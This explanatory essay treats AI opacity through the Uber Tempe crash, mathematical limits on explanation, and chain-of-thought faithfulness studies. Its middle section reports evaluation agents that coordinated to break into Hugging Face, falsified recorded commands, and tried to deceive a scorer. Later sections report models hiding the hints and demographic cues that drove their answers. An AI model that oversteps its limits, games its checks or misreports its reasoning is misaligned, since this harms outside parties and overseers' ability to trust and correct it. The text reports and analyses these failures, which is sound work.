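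Both decisions contain embedded values. The pause reflects how Uber weighed two kinds of error, much as the lender had to weigh missed defaults against wrongful refusals. Uber accepted a delay in real emergencies in return for fewer false alarms, and relied on the operator to compensate. Giving goals to pedestrians only near crosswalks reflects an assumption about who will be on the road. People at Uber could have found either decision in the design, but the woman crossing the road had no way to see it. This was opacity by secrecy, and it lasted until the logs revealed the decisions after her death. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after a change of classification, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a collision.

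The NTSB's timeline does not show why the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. Finding out might have required interpreting the part of the system that classified objects from sensor readings. The investigators did not need to know, because a car that discards an object's movement history whenever it reclassifies the object is dangerous whatever causes the reclassification.

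The NTSB blamed the crash on the operator, not on the system's opacity. She was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during testing without fully replacing it. These were failures by people who could have acted differently, so the crash is a poor example of the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

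### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is told about a flaw in a program and must exploit it to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but between 11 and 13 July, many of them worked together to break into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

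OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released.

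The investigators had two main records, a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words).

These records were far less complete at first. During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they tried to trace a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had written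 them and another six to a likely agent. Without the check, they might have published an account based on the first set alone.

### What the agents were trying to do

The attack seems to have begun with tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. This is strong evidence, partly because it doesn't depend on what any agent wrote about its reasons.

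Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to get the flags without solving the tasks. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated to get a flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to deceive a nonexistent scorer, and attacked another company partly to learn how the scorer worked.

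Wijk and colleagues think that most agents were looking for information about the scorer more than for answers. OpenAI's report instead describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Hugging Face's account was similar to OpenAI's, and Adrien Carreira, one of the employees who wrote it, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The difference matters for prevention because keeping solutions away from agents would help if they were looking for answers, but would do little about agents that already had the flag and were trying to hide how they had got it.

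To infer motives, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and label the reasons they gave. The model found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 showed both interests. It also found that 66 wanted credentials or shared infrastructure, 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

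Wijk and colleagues say they did not have time to check these labels carefully and that the two leading motives were often hard to separate. The disagreement with OpenAI is therefore about which of two overlapping motives came first, and the evidence for that is one model's judgement of what other agents wrote. The circumstances give some support to the investigators' reading. Agents that already knew their flag had no need to steal it, and many had concluded that their task had no legitimate solution.

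The transcripts give clearer evidence that many agents recognised the attack was out of bounds, because they wrote that it was. Very few held back. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that declined to take part after identifying the activity as malicious. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but the investigators found none that tried to. This interpretation assumes that the chain of thought faithfully reflects what drove the behaviour, which only experiments can test.

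### A value that nobody chose

People had decided that the car in Tempe should pause before braking, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have decided that helping other agents cheat mattered more than leaving another company's computers alone. OpenAI traces this priority to training. In one example, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. Such rewards make similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating and unauthorised probing of infrastructure had become more common as training went on.

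OpenAI also thinks that training agents to collaborate through an official tool taught them to look for collaborators when they did not have the tool. This is plausible, and it resembles the way the lender's network came to rely on postcode. But a rise in a behaviour during training does not establish which rewards caused it. To find out, someone would have to retrain the model without those rewards and compare the results. The independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation relies on OpenAI's own account.

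In later experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the addition of the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the test conditions, but it doesn't show what in the model produced the behaviour or when it might return.

### How far the records can be trusted

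In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, agents falsified the recorded command or its result while testing ways to fool the scorer they imagined. The examples the investigators found were all small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, or if OpenAI and the investigators were describing different cases.

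The investigators looked for agents that planned to manipulate their own chains of thought and found none. This is some reason to trust the reasoning text more than the record of actions, although a model can write misleading reasoning without planning to.

There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, using about $400,000 in computing credits. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. In another case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made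 too much of it, since other agents on the board had approved the submission.

Wijk and colleagues say they noticed no deliberate deception by the model but are not confident they would have detected it. Their account of one opaque system therefore depends largely on another opaque system. They also point out that nobody could have investigated so much material in that time without AI.

The investigators do not know why a large group of agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, or why some agents thought that Hugging Face might host part of the test. They could not question the research model or rerun it on solvable tasks because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

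OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say the report notes any omission important to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond the computing credits, but they admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The NTSB also relied on Uber for its data, but it could check that data against video, police measurements of the car's braking and visits to the road, and it did not need Uber's approval to publish.

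### From act to disclosure

The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI discovered its own role a week later. OpenAI's account of the preceding weeks shows that it could have learned of the danger much earlier:

- In mid-May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on an internal server. By 26 May, some had gained access to the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the access.
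- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, heavy use by agents brought the server down. OpenAI found that they had taken control of it, made repairs, and resumed cyber testing on 7 July.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to the connection the next day, and OpenAI made it public on 21 July.

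OpenAI's announcement came five days after the victim's. OpenAI first described the message board publicly at a security conference on 5 August, about 12 weeks after the first notes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the events before the attack as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board in early July.

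The notes were in words, on a server that OpenAI ran, and its staff had seen some of them, so structural opacity cannot explain this delay. A rule to stop the test after such a discovery would have helped more than better tools for reading networks. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted the attack from the notes. An agent asking for a missing file looks fairly harmless, and the people who later reviewed training records were looking for behaviour that OpenAI by then knew to be dangerous.

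METR wants companies to routinely log incidents like the one involving Hugging Face and to have the motives behind the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

### A flight recorder for robots

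Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, who studies responsible technology, argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could establish how and why a robot had caused an accident and who was accountable. They thought robots were unlikely to win the public's trust without one.

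The Tempe car's logs held timestamped records of the classifications, the predicted paths and the start of the one-second pause. Investigators could explain the crash well from these logs because people had designed the steps between perception and braking, and an engineer could look up what each step meant.

A standard recorder would also have helped in the Hugging Face investigation. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Most transcripts also had gaps, often because a virtual machine had reset and erased recent activity. A recorder that the agents could not reach would have prevented much of this loss of information, along with the falsified commands.

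A record of an agent's inputs and outputs would still not show why the model produced those outputs. The lender's networks A and B, for example, would leave identical logs for every past applicant. Recording every internal value too would distinguish them, but with a large model somebody would still have to interpret those values.

A more practical improvement would be to preserve the exact version of the model and its settings so that investigators could replay the incident and change one thing at a time. For example, they could tell the agents truthfully how the scorer worked and see whether the attack still happened. That would be much better evidence of motive than labels on reasoning text. But it would require access to the model, which OpenAI did not give its investigators, and it would show which circumstances mattered but not how the model weighed them.

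### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually know much less than these investigators did. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. Researchers searched public documents for 45 kinds of information about each agent and invited its developer to comment. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of how they behaved as agents.

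The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies that build the underlying models on whether they disclose 100 items, including their training data, the computing power they used and what they know about the model's effects after release. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the indicators were tougher and less open companies were added, so the drop does not mean that every company became more secretive.

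Both indexes measure secrecy by counting what companies have published. A developer could score 100 and still be unable to explain why its model chose a particular action. Hugging Face would also have had no warning in June from a perfect score, because a company can publish only what it has noticed about its own agents.

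## Mathematical results on what can be explained

Audits and investigations cover only the systems examined, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every system of a given kind. A proof could therefore show, in principle, that some opacity remains no matter what the owner discloses or how skilled the reader is. How much the existing proofs establish depends on the definition of explanation each one uses.

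### Most rules have no short description

Suppose the lender replaces its three inputs with a form of 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to fill it in. A lending rule approves or refuses each of them, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. There are 2^(k+1) − 1 descriptions at most k bits long, and each can describe at most one rule. If k is 11 less than 1,048,576, there are enough descriptions for fewer than one rule in a thousand. Almost every rule therefore needs a description of about a million bits, or roughly 131,000 characters, which is about as long as the full list of decisions. A cleverer notation would only change which few rules have short descriptions.

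For most rules, even a description that is allowed some mistakes must be long. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that for a rule picked at random, any description much shorter than the full list will almost certainly get at least a quarter of the cases wrong. (Tossing a coin gets half of them wrong.) Rao claims this for descriptions nearly as long as the list, but the proof works only up to about 18% of that length, and longer descriptions can get fewer wrong. For the 20-question form, 18% of the list is about 189,000 bits, or nearly 24,000 characters.

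The rules that networks learn, however, are not typical of all possible rules. A typical rule's decisions look like a million coin tosses, so seeing 10,000 of them doesn't help predict the next. A network that learns from 10,000 past applicants and then does well on new ones must have found a pattern, and a pattern makes a shorter description possible. The network is itself such a description. One with 20 inputs and 300 units contains about 6,600 numbers, which at 16 bits each take up 106,000 bits, about a tenth of the full list of decisions. Some rules have far shorter descriptions, such as "approve anyone with at least 12 yes answers", which takes one line. Rules without a short description are extremely common among possible rules, but that isn't evidence that any lender uses one.

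### Kolmogorov complexity and the gap theorem

Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure of description length, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given text or rule. A text that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, whereas a random text of the same length has no program much shorter than itself. Switching to another programming language changes a text's complexity by at most a fixed amount. The length of any program that produces a rule is an upper limit on the rule's complexity, but no general method can find the exact value.

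Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model. His complexity-gap theorem is that if an explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must give different results for at least one input. This is because if they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation.

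The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, so an explanation that is wrong about a single form out of 1,048,576 would satisfy it. Most regulators would welcome an explanation that accurate.

Rao uses the theorem to argue that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. His argument depends on the error becoming serious as models outgrow human understanding, but the lower bound he proves doesn't increase as they do. The bound is the smallest amount by which any one output could differ, which for a credit score might be a hundredth of a point. He has therefore proved his claim only if "negligible" means no error on any input. He also thinks some laws implicitly demand the impossible, which would be true of a law that required complete accuracy from a short explanation.

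### Four conditions that cannot hold together

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also take into account how well the system performs. Their inequality relates three quantities:

- Log-perplexity measures how badly the system predicts the right output. If it gave the right output a probability of 1/8, the log-perplexity is 3 bits, because 8 is 2^3. If it was certain and correct, the figure is zero.
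- A completely faithful explanation is a text from which a fixed program can calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability of every output the system might give.
- The conditional complexity of the environment is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input.

On average, log-perplexity plus the length of a completely faithful explanation is at least the conditional complexity of the environment, up to a constant and a small logarithmic term.

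To see why, suppose the right answer to some question has a complexity of 5,000 bits, and a system gives that answer a probability of 1/8. Someone with a completely faithful explanation of the system can calculate the probability of each answer and give likely answers short codes, so about three bits are enough to pick out the right one. If the explanation were only 1,000 bits long, it and the code would together produce the answer from little more than 1,003 bits. But no program shorter than 5,000 bits can do that, so the explanation must be longer or the system must have given the right answer a far lower probability.

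According to Suzuki and Wang, it follows that four conditions cannot all hold:

1. The system operates in a complex environment.
2. It performs well.
3. People can understand its explanation.
4. The explanation is completely faithful.

They assume only that nobody can understand an explanation that is too long, and do not try to define understanding. They give some figures for human limits, such as the record for memorising digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. By comparison, a fairly small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. They recommend giving up the fourth condition and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

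The proof seems sound, but it covers less than this conclusion suggests. In their sense, a completely faithful explanation must reproduce what the system does but doesn't have to give a reason for it. If the lender's network refuses an applicant, the word "refused" is a completely faithful explanation of how it treats her form. Suzuki and Wang note that the same mathematics applies if the network's internal values count as part of its output. In that case "refused" would no longer be completely faithful, because it leaves out those values.

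The inequality is also weaker than it appears. One way to produce an answer is to write it out, so its complexity is never much greater than its length. For a yes-or-no decision, the complexity is no more than a constant, and the inequality implies nothing about the lender. For a 500-word reply from a language model, the inequality can never require an explanation much longer than 500 words, which is short enough for anyone to read.

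Nobody can check how complex the environment is, either. Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of computing their measure in practice. They hypothesize that human language is complex, which they find plausible because no system before large models wrote text well.

The paper's appendix gives a more hopeful result, describing arbitrarily complex environments in which a system with a short explanation comes extremely close to the best possible performance. Each one is a very simple environment changed slightly at two outcomes that are hard to describe. A system that ignores the change performs almost as well as one that accounts for it. These environments are artificial, but they show that a complex environment does not by itself make a simple model perform badly.

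### Long descriptions and black boxes

High complexity rules out a short summary of everything a system does, but it does not stop people from following a single decision. For example, in a telephone directory with a million names and a random ten-digit number for each, the numbers take up about 33 million bits, and no summary of them is much shorter. Nobody could memorise the directory, but nobody would call it a black box, because anyone can follow the path from a name to a number.

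A system with low complexity can also be hard to understand. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules, the training code and a record of how to generate the random numbers would be enough to recreate its network, and would be far shorter than the list of its weights. AlphaZero's play is therefore quite simple by Kolmogorov's measure. But a chess player who read all that code would still not know why AlphaZero had sacrificed a knight.

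The measure does not count how much calculation the short program does to reach its result, and that calculation is the part people cannot follow. Suzuki and Wang list running time among the things their theorem does not cover. Nobody has yet proved an equally general theorem about this form of opacity, even though it is closer to what Burrell meant by the scale and form of a learned model.

### Explaining a region instead of the whole

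Rao finds that an explanation can be much simpler if it covers only part of a model's behaviour. He starts with smooth models, whose output never changes by more than L times the change in the inputs. To imitate such a model everywhere, he divides the possible inputs into a grid and records one output for each cell. The number of cells grows roughly as (L/δ)^d, where δ is the allowed error and d is the number of inputs.

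For the lender's original two-unit network, L is about 2.24. Keeping the error in the score below 0.05 requires dividing each of the three inputs into 39 intervals, which makes 59,319 cells. With 20 inputs and the same L, it requires 100 intervals per input, which makes 10^40 cells.

That many cells are enough but may not be necessary. The two-unit network's formulas fit on two lines, so explaining it does not take 59,319 numbers. Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov proved in 1959 that some smooth functions need descriptions that grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao says that his lower bound confirms this, but it grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

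A single number can approximate the scores of everyone close to a given applicant. Anyone within about 0.022 of the first applicant across the three inputs has a score within 0.05 of hers. So "people almost identical to you score about 0.3" is a short and accurate local explanation, but it gives her no reason for the refusal. Rao argues that local explanations stay short even for larger neighbourhoods, but his proof fails there because it leaves out the outputs that a longer explanation would have to store.

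A well-chosen region can give a much better explanation. Whenever an applicant's postcode number is at least twice her income, h1 is zero, and her score depends only on postcode and years. Anyone in this region gets the loan if those two add up to at least 1.5. The first applicant is in the region, with a postcode of 0.9 and an income of 0.4, and her total is 1.1, which is below the threshold. This explanation is short, exact and useful, although it covers only a quarter of all possible combinations of the inputs. The theorems here don't rule out such explanations. With 300 units, though, there may be an enormous number of regions, and someone has to find the ones that matter.

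Another way to shorten an explanation is to require accuracy only on realistic cases. Rao calculates that if data with 1,000 measurements lie close to a ten-dimensional structure, the explanation's length depends on the ten dimensions, not the 1,000 measurements. This may well be why simple summaries of large models often work. But the approach risks missing values that nobody chose. An explanation that mentioned only income would have fitted all the lender's past cases, even for network B, which relied on postcode.

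### Questions that are hard to answer about networks

An explanation may exist but take too much computing time to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer four questions about decision trees, linear models (which add up weighted inputs and apply a threshold) and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "quick" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other labels mark problems with no known method that is always quick, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

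| Question about a refused applicant | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could changing at most k answers get her the loan? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Do these particular answers guarantee refusal, whatever the others are? | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| Do any k or fewer of her answers guarantee refusal? | NP-complete | Quick | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
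| How many of the ways to complete a partly filled form lead to approval? | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Questions about a network's behavior are hard to answer because networks can carry out logical operations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) gives 1 only when both are 1, and a unit that computes max(0, 1 − a) swaps 0 and 1. A network built from such units can represent any logical formula. A quick way to answer these questions for every network would therefore also solve logic problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

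Barceló and colleagues proved that the first question can get harder as networks get deeper. Under a standard type of assumption, and for networks whose weights do not have too many digits, it is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six.

All these results concern the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. They show that every quick method fails on some networks, but a lender's network may not be one of them. Short answers are also often quick to find. With 300 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 4.5 million ways to change up to three answers, and a computer running the network 10,000 times a second would try them all in under eight minutes. Trying every combination of ten changes would take more than four million years. But an applicant can do little with a list of ten changes, so failing to find one matters less to her than the theorem might suggest.

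The table also makes decision trees look better than they are. "Quick" means quick for the size of the tree, and the tree can be huge. A tree for the rule "at least 12 yes answers out of 20" needs 293,930 endpoints, because each sequence of answers needs its own path. A linear model can express the same rule by counting the yes answers. A model's readability therefore depends on both its type and how well its form suits the rule.

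### Finding the part of a network that matters

Researchers studying a network's internals often look for a circuit, a subset of its units and connections that reproduces some behaviour without the rest. In the region where postcode is at least twice income, h2 alone is a circuit for the lender's decisions. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed how much computation such searches require in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They found that many versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest circuit, are intractable in the worst case, often even when an approximate answer would be enough.

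Some less ambitious searches are feasible and may be enough. An engineer with a 300-unit network and a set of test cases can switch off one unit at a time, leaving it off if the decisions stay the same. She repeats this until removing any one of the remaining units would change a decision. That takes at most about 45,000 rounds of testing, whereas an exhaustive search would cover 2^300 subsets. She may miss a smaller circuit elsewhere in the network, but she has one that works on her test cases.

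A circuit that matches the full network on tested inputs may fail on others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this weakness by using verification software to prove that the circuit and the network agree on every input in a continuous range, including untested ones. In experiments on image-processing models, the resulting circuits were much more robust than those from standard methods. The lender's two-unit network is simple enough for a proof of this kind by hand. If postcode is at least twice income, 2 × income − postcode cannot be positive, so h1 is always zero. Large language models are much harder to verify. Someone must also first state a range of inputs that covers the cases of interest, because a guarantee for photographs with slightly different lighting does not extend to an entirely new scene.

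The engineer may also find several circuits that work equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Suppose a rule approves applicants who answer yes to exactly one of two questions. A network could check that at least one answer is yes but not both, or it could check separately for "yes, no" and "no, yes". The two methods give the same result in all four cases, and the values of the network's units may fit both descriptions.

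This complicates the idea of a faithful explanation. If two circuits run in parallel and either could produce the output alone, an explanation that names only one is misleading. An engineer can discover the overlap by switching off each circuit in turn and then both together. If two descriptions agree about the result of every intervention, it may not matter to the lender or its applicants which one she picks. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. Their experiments don't establish how common such ambiguity is in large networks, which have many more candidate circuits but also many more ways to tell them apart.

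### Dividing the credit among inputs

Many post hoc methods give each input a share of the credit or blame for a decision. Two of the best known, SHAP and integrated gradients, are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a chosen baseline case. They are also linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

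In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any method with these two properties can do no better than random guessing at some ordinary tasks, such as predicting how the output will change if an input changes slightly. This holds if the models the method has to explain are varied enough, as neural networks are. For the lender's network, SHAP measures how much the score changes when each of the applicant's values replaces the baseline value, averaged over every order of making the replacements. To show what can go wrong, the table gives the shares for the first applicant, whose score was 0.3, with two different baselines.

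| Baseline (income, postcode, years) | Baseline score | Income's share | Postcode's share | Years' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | +0.40 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |

Both rows add up correctly. A little more income or a slightly lower postcode number would not help her, for the reason given in the first section, although the first row suggests that either would. In the second row, the baseline is someone from her own district, so the effect of her postcode disappears. A lender that wanted to hide the penalty could choose that baseline and still report the shares truthfully.

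Suzuki and Wang point out that this impossibility result does not apply to every kind of explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues found that running the model repeatedly can work better than these methods once someone knows exactly what they want to find out. For example, to find out whether district matters, the applicant's advisers could resubmit her application with a different postcode.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

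Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can ever understand or verify an AI system, but it rules out only a method that works for every program.

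The theorem rules out only methods that work for every possible program. It does not prevent anyone from proving something about one particular program, and engineers regularly do. It also does not apply to a network with a fixed size and a limited range of inputs, because such a network always finishes its calculation. A computer that ran the lender's network 10,000 times a second could check all 1,048,576 forms in under two minutes. It could then answer any question about the network's decisions on those forms, although possibly nobody could summarise the results.

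A language model that reads at most a fixed amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs. But if it distinguishes 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, and checking them all would take too much computation. A method that exploits the model's structure might need less.

Rice's theorem is more relevant to agents that write and run their own programs. It implies that no checker can correctly decide, for every program an agent might write, whether running it would delete a hospital's records. But a checker can approve only the programs it can prove safe and block the rest. It would then never approve a dangerous program, but it would block some harmless ones. The agent's usefulness would depend on how many harmless programs the checker blocked.

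### Whether the useful abilities are the unexplainable ones

Some valuable abilities can be explained, such as sorting a list or adding up a tax bill, which short programs do perfectly. Most rules with no short description are worthless. A lender that used a typical rule from the opening count would be deciding a million cases by something like a coin toss. So although these theorems might suggest that the abilities worth having are exactly the ones nobody can explain, that claim is false if taken literally. Longo and Kudina come close to it when they describe opacity as necessary for what AI systems achieve.

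A weaker claim is much more plausible, namely that no short text can replace a system whose value lies in a very large number of unrelated facts. A language model that can name the capital of every country and the side effects of thousands of drugs must store that information. But this only prevents a short summary of everything the model stores, which few people want. An applicant wants to know what counted against her, and an investigator might want to know whether an agent would attack another company's computers to find out how a test is scored.

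Some of these narrower questions may still be very hard to answer. AlphaZero's reasons for a move could be difficult to state even though its complexity is low, and the worst-case results leave open the possibility that, for some networks, no feasible search can find the answer to a simple question. But nobody has proved that this is true of trained networks in general. The lender can at least measure how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model by training one on the same records and comparing it with the current model on new applicants.

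## Experiments on whether models reveal their values

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had to rely on what the agents wrote about their own reasons. Controlled experiments can test how reliable such text is. Researchers supply the cause of a decision, by adding a hint to a question or training a goal into a model, and then check whether the model's behaviour or chain of thought reveals that cause.

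### Hints that change an answer

The process inside a model may be too complex to establish, as *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) points out, but researchers can insert a known cue and measure its effect. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They wrote prompts that favoured a particular answer, for example by attributing it to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, but their chains of thought did not mention the cue, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

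Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. The researchers ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model now answers C. They count its reasoning as faithful if it mentions the professor and unfaithful if it gives only chemical reasons. They ignore questions where the hint didn't change the answer, because there was no influence to report.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not evidence of candour. When training rewarded models for exploiting a hint, they learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.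 *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the study as concluding that reading chains of thought can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

Young repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included one. Faithfulness, measured by how often a model acknowledged the hint, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted faithfulness better than its size did.

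These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The choice of method might explain a ten-point gap between models, but the gap between the best and worst models is much too large for that.

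A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer learns much less than a developer who can read the reasoning.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases where models used a hint to answer a question but wrote that they saw none.

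Some researchers think this test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to check option C, but the chemistry it then writes down might determine its answer. An investigator asking why the model checked C would still be missing the main cause, though. Researchers can also test for unfaithfulness without hints, by asking two logically contradictory questions and checking whether a model argues for the same answer to both. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

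### Hiring decisions and the reasons given for them

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether a candidate's race and sex could influence a hiring model in the same unstated way. They gave models real information technology résumés and changed the names to signal race and sex. Every prompt included an instruction against bias.

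In a simple version of the task, the four downloadable models had gaps of less than 2 percentage points between the interview rates of Black and White candidates. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, location and description of its culture. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Those gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, as outside audits have also found in several recent models.

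A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or sex in the written justifications. The most direct test used Claude 4 Sonnet's extended reasoning, in a setting where its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Changing the demographic signal changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge the signal's influence in any of these cases. With a sample of 63, the true rate of acknowledgement could still be as high as about 5%. A few of the decisions may also have changed by chance, leaving no influence to acknowledge, but chance would not favour the same groups so consistently.

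Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model reads:

1. They ran a separate set of invented texts through the model and averaged the activations for each racial group.
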